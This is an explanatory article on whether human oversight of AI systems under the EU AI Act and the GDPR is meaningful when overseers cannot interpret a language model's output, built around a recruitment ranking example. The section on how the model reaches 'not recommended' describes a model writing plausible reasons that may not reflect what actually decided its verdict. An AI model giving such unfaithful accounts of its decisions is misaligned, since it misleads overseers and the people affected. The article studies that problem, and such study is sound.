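# Whether human oversight is meaningful when operators cannot interpret an AI system's output

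## What it means to interpret an AI system's output

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person monitors its output and can accept, disregard or override it, or stop the system. Lawmakers rely on this as a safeguard when software helps make decisions about people. For example, a recruiter with 200 applications for one post might use a large language model (a neural network, such as a GPT model, that has billions of learned numbers and writes text one piece at a time) to rank them. The applicant ranked 143rd is marked "not recommended", with a paragraph of reasons, such as little experience of leading a team and frequent changes of employer. The recruiter must approve or reject the ranking but cannot see how the model produced it. Can a person who cannot interpret a system's output meaningfully oversee the system?

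In the European Union the recruiter's problem is also a legal one. The AI Act, a 2024 regulation, sets demanding requirements for high-risk AI systems. These are systems used for purposes the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, credit scoring or border control, or systems that form a safety part of a regulated product. Point 4(c) of *Article 14*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires such a system to be provided to its users in a form that enables the people overseeing it to interpret its output correctly. That duty falls on the provider, the organisation that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. *Article 26*, in the Commission's edition, requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system in its work (here the recruiter's employer), to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority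 and to support them. Neither duty applies yet. Under an amendment of July 2026, both start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for systems inside products covered by Annex I, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council statement published by the EU's diplomatic service, the EEAS.

### What an overseer may need to know

"Interpreting" an output can have several senses. The simplest is knowing what the output means, which is not always obvious. "Not recommended" might mean that the applicant fails a stated requirement, or only that 142 others ranked higher. A figure of 35% on a loan file could be the chance of default within a year, the chance of default over the whole life of the loan, or the applicant's percentile rank among all applicants. A good manual can usually clarify which meaning is intended.

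An overseer may also need to know how reliable the output is in the case at hand, and the system's average reliability is of limited help with that. A ranking tool that agrees with experienced recruiters nine times in ten could still do much worse on CVs translated from Polish, or on those of people returning to work after years of caring for a relative, and the overseer may be reviewing one of these.

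Interpreting an output also means knowing why the system produced it, including which facts about the applicant raised or lowered the result. This matters most when the real reason would be unlawful. In a list, an applicant ranked low for lacking a forklift licence looks the same as one ranked low for having a foreign-sounding surname. The European Commission's overview *AI Act* includes this difficulty among the reasons for the law. People often cannot find out why a system made a decision, so they struggle to judge whether it unfairly disadvantaged someone who applied for a job or a public benefit.

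A person can have one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. Few people could explain why a weather forecast gives a 70% chance of rain, yet they know what the figure means, and years of records show how often such forecasts come true. Someone can also know why a simple lending score came out as it did without knowing what it means or how reliable it is.

### A score that a person can read

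Suppose a bank estimates the risk that a borrower will default with this formula:

log-odds of default = −2 + 0.8 × (missed payments) − 0.5 × (years in the current job)

The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The formula 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds)) converts log-odds back to a probability.

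An applicant has missed 3 payments and has spent 2 years in the job. The sum is −2 + 2.4 − 1 = −0.6, which is a default risk of about 35%. With one fewer missed payment, the sum would be −1.4 and the risk about 20%. With one more year in the job instead, the sum would be −1.1 and the risk about 25%. The loan officer can see how each fact affected the result. Each missed payment multiplies the odds of default by about 2.2, and each year in the job multiplies them by about 0.6, whatever else is in the file.

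This helps the officer when the score is wrong. If the applicant can show that one of the three missed payments was the bank's booking error, the officer can remove it and see the risk fall from 35% to 20%, which may well turn a refusal into a loan. The officer can also see what the formula leaves out. Someone who changed employers last month after twenty years in the same trade counts as having no years in the job, and the officer could write that down and defend it as a reason to override the score.

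The formula contains no evidence of its own reliability. If the bank fitted it to borrowers from good years, the true risk in a recession might be 50% when the formula gives 35%. The officer cannot detect this error by examining the 0.8, and needs records of how past borrowers with similar scores fared.

### How a language model arrives at "not recommended"

The recruiter's software produces its ranking very differently. It first cuts the input (the instructions, the job advertisement, the CV) into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers, often thousands long. The lists then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, information passes between the lists, so that the numbers for "manager" reflect that the word before it was "assistant". The layer then multiplies and recombines the lists using the model's weights, which are billions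 of numbers learned in training rather than entered by hand. Training adjusts each weight slightly, over and over, until the model predicts the next token of a huge body of text well. Further training adjusts the weights again so that the model's answers get good ratings.

The stack's final output is a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. The software turns the scores into probabilities and picks a token, usually partly at random. Suppose the text so far ends in "Verdict:" and the model gives 60% to "not", 35% to "recommended" and the rest to other tokens. The software draws "not", adds it to the text and runs the calculation again to get the next token, "recommended". Another draw could have given the same CV the opposite verdict. The 60% is the probability that "not" comes next. It is easy to mistake for a 60% chance that the applicant is unsuitable, which the procedure does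 not measure.

The model writes its paragraph of reasons in the same way, token by token, after it has written "not recommended". The reasons are text that plausibly follows such a verdict on such a CV, and they may or may not match what led to the verdict. An explanation is called faithful if it describes what actually produced the output. A model can write a fluent, sensible and even true explanation (the applicant really did change employers often) that is unfaithful because something else decided the verdict. Many current models write out their working before they give a verdict. The model then computes the verdict from text that includes the working, so the working can affect the verdict, but it may still leave out other influences.

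The recruiter cannot simply look at the weights the way the loan officer looks at the 0.8, most obviously because there are too many of them. A model that uses 100 billion weights for each token performs roughly 200 billion multiplications and additions to produce that token. At one operation per second, a person would need more than six thousand years to work through the arithmetic behind a one-token word such as "not".

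Size is probably the smaller part of the problem, though. A formula with a million named facts would be tedious to read, but a person could still read it. A language model's weights have no names. The same weight helps process forklift licences, French verbs and cake recipes, and its effect on this CV depends on the values of many others at that moment. The model has no line for "team leadership" with a number beside it. Nobody can find the model's structure by reading the weights, but researchers have built methods that recover some of it.

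As a rough substitute for the loan officer's subtraction, the recruiter can delete the job changes from the CV and run the model again. If the verdict is different, the cause may be the job changes, the altered wording, or chance. One rerun is therefore much weaker evidence than one subtraction, and a recruiter would need many reruns, with careful variations, to learn what the officer learns in a few seconds.

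### Complexity and secrecy

A model is opaque when people cannot follow how it gets from input to output. The cause can be complexity, as with the language model, or secrecy, which can make even a simple formula opaque. If the bank had bought its lending score from a company that keeps the formula secret, the loan officer would see only "35%".

In 2020 the UK exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades based on each school's past results, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The Royal Statistical Society had offered to help review the algorithm but met with non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement, according to *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper on human oversight by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which supervises how EU institutions handle personal data. Statisticians could surely have followed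 a calculation of that kind, but they had difficulty getting access to it.

Secrecy and complexity require different remedies. Disclosure solves secrecy, and sometimes a single page is enough. It does little about complexity, because even the complete weights of an open-weight language model, which anyone can download, are billions of unlabeled numbers. Recruiters will often face both problems at once. The maker of a recruitment tool commonly rents a language model from another company over the internet and never sees the weights. As the provider, the maker owes the recruiter an interpretable system but cannot use any method that needs access to the model's internal activity.

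The Act eases this problem a little by requiring companies that supply general-purpose models to document what each model can and cannot do for those who build systems with it, as the European Commission explains in its answers to common questions about the Act. This documentation helps in judging how reliable the model is in general, but it was written before the applicant in place 143 applied, so it can hardly explain the verdict on that applicant.

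### Which systems the duty covers

Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that can serve many tasks and that other companies can build into their own systems. The European Commission, citing the Act's recitals, treats models as components that become AI systems only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface. High-risk status applies to the system, not the model, and depends on the system's intended purpose. The same model can write birthday speeches in one product and rank job applicants in another, and only the second product has to meet the duty to make output interpretable. The boundary between models and systems may be hard to draw, since definitions of an "AI model" are sparse and mostly derive from definitions of systems, as *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out.

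The European Commission's *Employment* classifies a recruitment tool that scores and ranks candidates as high-risk even where recruiters keep full discretion to override it, because the ranking is a primary input to their decision. A tool that only schedules interviews, or checks a professional licence against an official register, falls outside the high-risk rules. Putting a person at the end of the process therefore does not take a system out of the high-risk category, and that person needs to be able to interpret its output because they make the final decision.

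General chatbots are a harder case because people can use them for recruitment even though they are not sold for that purpose. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would classify a broadly marketed general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service would not suffice if the advertising promotes them. The draft also notes that deployers may take on a provider's obligations when they change a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that uses an ordinary chatbot to rank applicants could therefore become responsible for giving its own recruiter the means to interpret the output. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

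These rules were to apply to recruitment from 2 August 2026, but EUR-Lex's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026) records that Parliament passed the amendment in June with 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, and delayed the rules by sixteen months for the listed uses and twelve for regulated products. The European Commission had proposed a delay because technical standards and other aids to compliance were late. The amendment also removed machinery from the Act's direct scope, and the Commission may add AI requirements to the machinery rules instead.

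The reform left the text of Article 14 unchanged. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the whole reform is more cosmetic than real and mainly buys time. Raposo also thinks the Act requires too much of high-risk systems, but even those who disagree can accept the point about time as it applies to the duty to interpret, since companies have longer to meet the same duty.

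### Meaningful and symbolic oversight

The EDPS calls human oversight meaningful when a person's active involvement improves the quality of decisions, and contrasts this with oversight as a procedural formality or symbolic gesture. The Commission gives an example that fits the symbolic kind well, in which a ride-hailing platform formally has human oversight, but the algorithm alone sets drivers' pay and appeals rarely change anything.

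Under this definition, the test of oversight is its result. A recruiter who knows nothing about the model passes if they reread the CVs and catch the ranking's mistakes. A recruiter who approves every verdict fails, even if they receive a perfect explanation of each one. Intervening is not enough either, because if a recruiter overturns twenty verdicts and twelve of them were right, the list has probably got worse. The definition therefore leaves open whether an overseer needs to understand the system, which becomes partly a question for experiment. The EDPS does want designers to help overseers by providing confidence scores that show how reliable an output is and a clear rationale for how the system reached it.

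One well-known obstacle is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it. It differs from overreliance, which means following an AI system's output when it is wrong. A recruiter who approves a correct ranking without checking it shows automation bias, but the bias does no harm in that case. The EDPS regards a decision as equivalent to an automated one when people accept the output mainly because a machine produced it, even if a person signs the decision. The risk grows when the material is specialised and the overseers feel unqualified to challenge the system. A recruiter given an opaque ranking is in a similar position, and may also mistake reading the paragraph of reasons for checking it.

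The EDPS notes that overseers may also let an output stand when they can see it is doubtful, because they fear the consequences of overriding one that later turns out to have been right. A better explanation of the ranking would do little for a recruiter in that position, who needs an employer that accepts occasional mistaken overrides.

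## What the law requires when no interpretation tool exists

An employer can train its recruiters well, forgive their mistaken overrides and still give them a ranking that they cannot interpret. Article 14 of the AI Act makes the provider responsible for this too. But the article refers to the interpretation tools "available", and a provider that builds on a large language model may have very few. The duty might then require only what those tools allow, or the product might be unlawful. No court has ruled on this, because the duty does not apply until December 2027. For now the best guides are the article's wording, the neighbouring articles and the case law on data protection.

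### The wording of Article 14(4)

Paragraph 4 requires the provider to supply the system so that overseers "are enabled, as appropriate and proportionate" to understand its relevant capacities and limitations, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output correctly, decide to disregard or override that output, and stop the system. In the European Commission's consolidated text, point (c), on interpretation, ends with the qualification "taking into account, for example, the interpretation tools and methods available".

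"Enabled" refers to what a person can do with the product, so a provider is not in breach if a recruiter ignores a clear table of error rates. But a provider can hardly comply by warning that its model is opaque, since the warning does not enable anyone to interpret the output.

The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" qualifies all five abilities, and paragraph 3 indicates that they should be measured against the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a law-firm analysis from In Principle, describes a light form of oversight for software that decides on pay rises, in which the overseer checks only that the overall results keep to a set level of parity, not individual decisions. Proportionality might allow something like that where each decision matters little, but it is a poor argument for giving the recruiter less help because the model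 is difficult to interpret. That difficulty does not lower the risk to the applicant and, if anything, raises it.

The word "correctly" matters a good deal for language models. A recruiter can read the reasons given under "not recommended", but if they are unfaithful, a recruiter who believes them has misinterpreted the output. In *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) turn the Act's requirements into questions for providers of recruitment software. They ask whether a general-purpose model generates the explanations and, if so, how providers deal with the risk that these are unreliable.

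The Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act ended point (c) differently. Overseers were to interpret the output "taking into account in particular the characteristics of the system" and the tools and methods available. "In particular" meant that a provider always had to consider the tools, while the final text's "for example" makes them one illustration in an open list. The removal of "the characteristics of the system" is harder to interpret. Under the old wording, the provider of an opaque model could have argued that opacity was one of these characteristics and that overseers could therefore be expected to interpret less. The final text gives that argument less support, although the legislators may have thought that "as appropriate and proportionate" covered the point. They also softened point (a), so that overseers now have to "properly understand" the system's relevant capacities and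 limitations rather than "fully understand" its capacities and limitations.

"Available" is also ambiguous, since it could mean tools that exist somewhere or tools that this provider can use. Under Article 8 of the Act, providers must meet the requirements in light of "the generally acknowledged state of the art", which favours the wider meaning. The difference matters for tools that read a model's internal activity, because a provider that rents a closed model cannot use them. If only the tools a provider can use counted, it could reduce its duty by choosing a supplier that discloses less.

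### Interpreting and explaining in Article 13

Article 13 requires the provider to make the system's operation transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions for use. The instructions must describe the system's technical capability to provide information that explains its output and, as a separate entry, include information that enables deployers to interpret the output. Both entries, which Punzi and colleagues reproduce in their checklist, are required only "where applicable".

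If interpreting an output meant having an explanation of it, one of these entries would be superfluous. That is a decent reason to think a person can interpret an output under the Act without knowing what caused it. The recruiter would need to know what "not recommended" means and how far to trust it for this applicant, but not necessarily which line of the CV caused that result.

Under Recital 72, part of the Act's preamble, however, high-risk systems should be designed so that deployers can understand how they work. Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding by themselves. Punzi and colleagues also argue that recruiters should understand why a candidate received a certain score, because otherwise they will struggle to detect errors or biased reasoning. This is a sensible account of what a recruiter needs, but it goes somewhat further than the wording of Articles 13 and 14.

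### Three readings of the duty

On a strict reading, a provider may not sell a high-risk system if no tool can make its output interpretable. *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act* (Panigutti, Hamon and colleagues, 2023) attributes this reading to commentators who expected transparent models to replace opaque ones. The reading gives weight to the word "correctly", and the preamble gives it some support. However, it makes interpretation tools a condition of sale, although the Act mentions them as an example of a means. It also fits badly with the rest of the Act, which has detailed rules for companies that build high-risk systems on general-purpose models. Those rules would apply to very little if the opacity of such models were enough to keep the systems off the market.

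A tool-dependent reading leads to nearly the opposite result. The provider must supply whatever interpretation tools exist, and if none exist it has no obligation under point (c). Panigutti and colleagues also report a view close to this, that providers could comply by using techniques for explaining opaque models. If compliance consists of using such techniques, it can go no further than they do. A provider could cite "available" and "where applicable" in support of this reading, but the grammar counts against it. The overseer must be able to interpret the output correctly, and the tools appear only in a phrase about what to take into account. Under paragraph 3, the provider is to build oversight measures into the system "when technically feasible" or else identify measures that the deployer can carry out. So where the drafters did allow for technical limits, they moved the work to the deployer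 instead of removing the requirement.

That leaves a result-based reading, on which the provider must ensure that an overseer can interpret the output correctly, but may do so by any suitable means. Panigutti and colleagues, several of whom worked for the Commission, defend a similar position. They argue that the Act neither requires explainable AI, meaning methods that give people reasons for a model's output, nor bans opaque systems, but relies on transparency, including documentation, and on human oversight. Their ties to the Commission make the paper good evidence of what the drafters intended, but weaker evidence of what the Court of Justice will decide. They were writing about the 2021 proposal, and the final text supports their argument better because it replaces "in particular" with "for example".

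The result-based reading seems the best of the three, and it is less lenient than it may look. Suppose the provider of the ranking tool has no method for explaining a verdict. It could still compare the tool's verdicts with those of experienced recruiters on 1,000 past applications. If they agree on 920 overall, but on only 66 of the 100 translated CVs, the recruiter learns to read translated CVs in full. The provider could also run every application ten times and flag those whose verdict changes. Punzi and colleagues' toolkit includes the related question of how the provider tells recruiters that two candidates' scores are too close to separate statistically. A recruiter with this information could interpret "not recommended" fairly well without seeing the model's internals.

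But the provider may find nothing that works, because it has too few past applications to estimate errors for the groups that matter, or because the verdicts vary so much that no summary helps. The result-based reading then has the same outcome as the strict one, since the provider owes a result it cannot deliver. The two readings differ in how often this happens. It would be rare if interpreting an output means knowing what it means and how reliable it is, and much more common if it also means knowing the model's actual reasons. The meaning of "interpret" therefore matters more in practice than the phrase about tools.

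### The overseer's competence and a second pair of eyes

The provider's duty depends partly on how skilled it may expect the overseers to be. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose competent overseers, so a provider can assume some skill. It could abuse this by writing instructions that only a statistician could follow and leaving the employer to find one. Punzi and colleagues address this problem in two of their questions, which ask what level of knowledge about AI the instructions require and whether deployers find them comprehensible. Article 26 also requires the deployer to suspend the system if risks or malfunctions arise, according to VDE, the German association for electrical engineering. An employer that notices strange rankings therefore cannot simply wait for a better explanation from the provider.

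Article 14(5) adds a check for remote biometric identification systems, and this check does not depend on interpreting the model. When such a system matches a face in a crowd to a name, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. They can do this by comparing the images themselves, without knowing how the software arrived at the match. The Act allows an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to someone losing their liberty, if the double check is disproportionate under EU or national law. The Act does not require a similar check in recruitment, so one recruiter may approve a ranking alone.

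### When a human decision counts as automated

Data protection law already applies to the recruiter, and in some respects it is more demanding. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The EU Court of Justice's December 2023 ruling in case C-634/21 makes it doubtful that a recruiter's approval exempts an employer's rankings from this rule.

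The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to pay what they owe. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving such a score. The applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score, and the agency explained its method only in general terms, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that the bank, not SCHUFA, had made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal.

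The Court wanted to close a gap much like the one in recruitment. If the bank alone had counted as the decision-maker, SCHUFA would not have had to give the applicant the information that the GDPR requires for automated decisions. The bank could not have given it either, because it did not know how the score was calculated.

If the recruiter reads only the top 20 of the 200 CVs and approves the rest of the list unchanged, the applicant ranked 143rd has a strong argument that the decision was automated. The Court set no numerical threshold for drawing strongly on a score. Its case also concerned a score that one company passed to another, so its reasoning may not apply to every tool that an employer runs itself. A recruiter who cannot interpret the tool's output well enough to tell good verdicts from bad ones can either assess the applicants afresh or follow the list, and following it risks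 making the decision legally an automated one. The EDPS, as described earlier, takes a similar view of people who accept an output mainly because a machine produced it.

The GDPR permits an automated decision if it is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented to it. When the decision rests on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. An employer that used the recruiter's approval to avoid Article 22 could therefore have to give the applicant a real human review.

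### What the affected person can demand

In February 2025, the Court ruled on what an explanation must contain in case C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation meets this standard. It might be enough to tell the person how far different data about them would have changed the result.

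The bank's lending formula easily meets the requirement, because the loan officer can tell the applicant how much lower the risk would have been with one fewer missed payment. Publishing a language model's weights would not meet it, because the weights are far less intelligible than the formula that the Court found inadequate. The model's own paragraph of reasons is intelligible, but further checks are needed to know whether it describes the principles "actually applied". The provider's most promising option is probably to rerun the application many times with one fact changed and report how often the verdict changes.

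A company that considers the information a trade secret must still give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. This procedure does not help when the company lacks the information because its supplier has kept it.

These GDPR rights cover automated decisions. For decisions that a person makes with a system's help, Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation from the deployer. It applies to most of the uses listed in Annex III, including recruitment, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the affected person believes that it harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must clearly explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. An employer can give the recruiter's own reasons if the recruiter actually reconsidered the case.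 But if the recruiter merely followed the system's ranking, that ranking was the main element of the decision, and the employer must explain it even though it may not understand it.

So an applicant may be entitled to more explanation than the overseer. On the result-based reading of Article 14, the recruiter does not need the model's reasons if there is another way to judge its output. But the applicant can ask for the principles applied to their data, at least where the decision counts as automated. An employer that chooses a system based only on its error rates might therefore satisfy the overseer and still be unable to answer the applicant.

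### The draft standard and the missing guidance

Technical standards will probably settle much of what Article 14 leaves open. According to the European Commission, if a provider follows a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, authorities must presume that its system meets the corresponding requirements unless they can prove otherwise. Before listing a standard, the Commission checks whether it accurately reflects the Act.

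The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines for the Act's harmonised standards in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research service. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management, and the others were still in development. The drafting process has also drawn criticism for being opaque. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) records a request to the Commission on 27 November to make the process more open.

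Human oversight has a separate draft standard, prEN 18229-3. In December 2025, the Spanish AI supervisor's practical guide to oversight (AESIA, 2025) still referred to a single draft covering logging, transparency and human oversight. DIN published the separate draft in Germany on 7 August 2026 as *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and it was open for public comment until 7 October. The full draft is available only for purchase, from 105.20 euros. According to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, it is meant mainly for organisations in any sector that put AI systems on the market or into service.

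DIN publishes the draft's table of contents free of charge. Clause 5.6 covers the interpretation of outputs and interpretation tools, with one part on output interpretation support for "designated persons", the draft's term for overseers, and another on training material for them. Clause 5.5.2 is headed "Testing for automation bias". If the final text keeps this clause as a requirement, providers will have to test how people behave when they use the system, which is closer to the result-based reading of Article 14 than a list of tools would be.

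The draft's table of contents lists a separate clause, 5.2.4, for cases in which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, but no heading covers cases in which interpretation is infeasible. The clauses on automation bias and output interpretation together fit within two pages of the roughly thirty-page document, whereas those on remote biometric identification run over three. There is little sign that the drafters have singled out the problem of uninterpretable language models. However, a table of contents is weak evidence of what a standard requires, and the text can still change after the public comments.

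The European Commission's guidelines do not yet fill the gap. Its draft guidelines on high-risk systems cover only which systems are high-risk. The Commission published the draft on 19 May 2026 and took comments until 23 July, according to its *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*. Secure Privacy, a compliance software company, reports that the Commission plans to adopt the final version by the end of 2026. The Commission promises further guidelines on how to meet the requirements for high-risk systems, and is preparing others on how responsibility is divided between the companies in a supply chain.

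Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission is taking comments until 15 January 2027 on a draft template for the fundamental rights impact assessment. Certain deployers, including public bodies and banks that score borrowers, must complete this assessment before they first use a high-risk system. They must describe in it how they will carry out human oversight, so before scoring any applicants, a bank would have to consider whether its loan officers can interpret the scores. Most private employers that use AI in recruitment do not have to complete the assessment.

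### Building on another company's closed model

Punzi and colleagues worked with software developers and compliance staff at the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo to determine what a provider of recruitment software would have to show. Their hypothetical system uses another company's general-purpose model, without further training, to extract information from CVs and job descriptions, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. A recruiter makes the final decision.

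The team broke Articles 9 to 15 of the Act and Annex IV, which covers technical documentation, into 94 checklist items. They also wrote 488 questions to help providers collect evidence for those items. A provider has to satisfy every item, so a strong answer on accuracy does not make up for a missing one on oversight. The toolkit was developed with a single bank, and its developers have not yet tested it with users in a working recruitment system. It is therefore better evidence of what a careful provider would need to know than of how many providers could obtain that information.

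For the function that scores applicants, Punzi and colleagues also list examples of evidence, and mark what becomes possible when the model is open:

| What the provider has to account for | Evidence with open or closed models | Further evidence with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Which facts about a candidate should predict job performance | Instructions given to the model; tests that remove items from CVs; advice from experts in the field | Analysis of how much each feature mattered |
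| How the system computes the score | The model maker's documentation; reasons for the chosen measures of accuracy and fairness | The scoring algorithm |
| How overseers can interpret the score | Results of interpretation methods that work on the system's output | Results of methods that attribute the score to parts of the input, using the model's internal representations |
| What happens when the model changes | Version control; fallback procedures; monitoring for unusual outputs | Internal tests that detect a decline after a change |

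The middle column contains more than one might expect, because a provider that can see only the outputs can still submit otherwise identical CVs with different surnames and check whether the score changes. The division in the last row seems a little too pessimistic, since a provider that rents a closed model could keep 300 test CVs, resubmit them after every update and compare the results. But it cannot look inside the model to see why the results changed, or insist on keeping the old version, unless its contract allows it.

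Even an open model stays opaque because it is so complex, so the right-hand column shows only what a provider can attempt. Later sections examine how well these methods work. Companies choose closed models for reasons that include better performance and a reputation for reliability.

The Act entitles a provider that builds on a general-purpose model to some information about the model, but less than the authorities get. The model's maker has to prepare two sets of documentation. The Annex XI set is for the EU's AI Office and national authorities, and it includes a detailed specification of the model and its training, along with the reasons for the main design choices. The Annex XII set is for companies that build on the model, and Punzi and colleagues describe its contents as high-level information that forms a strict subset of Annex XI. The sets differ because the Act protects trade secrets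 and gives the authorities a supervisory role. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models includes a standard documentation form, but it largely keeps the same division.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to makers of general-purpose models on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A company that builds recruitment software has no power to make such requests, although it is the one that must show that the finished system complies with the Act.

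Punzi and colleagues argue that the fuller documentation would help such companies meet their obligations, and it surely would help some of them. A provider that knew how and why the maker had trained the model as it did would have a better idea of where to look for errors. But even the entire Annex XI file describes the model in general, so an overseer would learn far more from it about how reliable the model is than about why it produced a particular output.

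### What a contract can repair

Article 25(4) is the Act's main remedy for this gap. The provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components must agree in writing on the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply. Through such an agreement, a recruitment software company could obtain advance notice of model updates, the right to keep using a version it has tested, the probability the model assigned to each word of its output, or results broken down by language. It could also ask for a statement of whether the model is suitable for high-risk uses, which Punzi and colleagues think model makers should provide.

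A small software firm that buys from one of the largest AI companies has too little bargaining power to dictate terms, and the supplier can cite trade secrecy as a respectable reason to refuse. The Act allows the AI Office to recommend voluntary model terms, but according to Punzi and colleagues, it has not published any. They point to model clauses that others have drafted, including a set for public procurement that the Commission supported.

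*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, describes AI supply chains as often far more complex and dynamic than the roles the Act defines. The recruitment firm may rent the model through a cloud company and buy its CV-reading software from another supplier, and under each agreement the supplier can pass on only the information it has.

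Article 25(4) refers to the generally acknowledged state of the art, so if nobody can produce a faithful account of why a model reached a verdict, the model's maker cannot owe one under a contract. The provider still has the same duty to the recruiter, and has to rely on tests of the output or choose a simpler model.

An employer that takes on a provider's obligations by turning an ordinary chatbot into a recruitment tool is in the weakest position. Article 25(2) generally requires the chatbot's original provider to cooperate and share the necessary information. But if that provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, the employer has no right to this help under Article 25(2).

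## Arguments about whether an overseer must understand the system

An employer that uses a chatbot to rank job applicants may leave its recruiter with almost no information about the model. The recruiter could still catch some bad rankings by reading the CVs. Philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists disagree about how much such checks can achieve, and about when an overseer also needs to know how the system works.

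### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that oversight exists to reduce risk. They consider an overseer effective if and only if the overseer has causal power, self-control, fitting intentions and epistemic access. Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through. An overseer with fitting intentions wants to reduce the risks while giving due weight to other people's interests. Epistemic access means that overseers have "sufficient knowledge of their decision situation".

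A recruiter can fail as an overseer for reasons unrelated to understanding the model. If the software emails the rejections before the recruiter opens the list, the recruiter has no causal power. By the 150th CV on a Friday afternoon, the recruiter may no longer be paying attention, even though the override button still works. Sterz and colleagues also describe a manager who must invite only the best candidates while also guarding against unfairness. These two roles can conflict, which threatens the manager's intentions as an overseer.

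Epistemic access means knowing what the system is doing, what could go wrong, how to intervene and what the intervention would achieve. Sterz and colleagues allow an overseer to be ignorant of some aspects of the situation if they know enough to achieve their aims. Explanations of the model can improve this access, as can expertise in the subject, practice with known system errors, and a tool that selects the outputs most in need of review. A recruiter who knows the job well, and knows where the ranking tool tends to fail, might therefore have enough access without knowing how the model works internally.

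If "sufficient" knowledge means whatever an overseer needs to reduce the risk, then effective overseers have it by definition, and the condition cannot settle whether they must know how the model works. Sterz and colleagues say they left the term vague deliberately, because different settings require different amounts of knowledge. A wider group of researchers adopted the four conditions at a 2025 seminar. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, Langer, Dachselt and colleagues report the group's suggested measures of effectiveness. One of these, whether overseers detect and override erroneous outputs, can be defined exactly.

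### How good an overseer has to be

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat the overseer's job as a problem in signal detection theory, which describes how well people pick out a signal from noise. Here the signal is a system error. The theory separates an overseer's sensitivity (how well they can tell wrong outputs from correct ones) from their response bias (how readily they report an error when they think they see evidence of one).

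Suppose every output is a yes or a no, so that overriding a wrong output makes it right and overriding a correct one makes it wrong. Let p be the share of outputs that are wrong, H the share of wrong outputs that the overseer overrides, and F the share of correct outputs that the overseer overrides. The accuracy after review is then:

(1 − p) + pH − (1 − p)F

The system alone achieves 1 − p. The overseer adds pH by correcting errors and subtracts (1 − p)F by spoiling correct outputs, so oversight raises accuracy only if pH is greater than (1 − p)F. With 1,000 outputs, of which 10% are wrong, it works out like this:

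| What the overseer does | Errors corrected, out of 100 | Correct outputs spoiled, out of 900 | Accuracy after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides nothing | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| Overrides 20% of outputs at random | 20 | 180 | 74% |
| H = 80%, F = 10% | 80 | 90 | 89% |
| H = 80%, F = 5% | 80 | 45 | 93.5% |

The random overseer does harm because nine out of ten of the outputs they override were right. Even an overseer who catches four errors in five can make decisions slightly worse if they also override one correct output in ten. For oversight to improve accuracy at this error rate, H has to be more than nine times F. If the provider improves the system until only 1% of its outputs are wrong, H has to be more than 99 times F, and the overseer in the last row, who helped at the higher error rate, would lower accuracy from 99% to about 95%.

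The condition is harder to meet when there are more than two possible answers, because an overseer who spots an error must also find the right answer. If the overseer in the last row does so for only half of the errors they catch, they correct 40 outputs and make 45 correct ones wrong.

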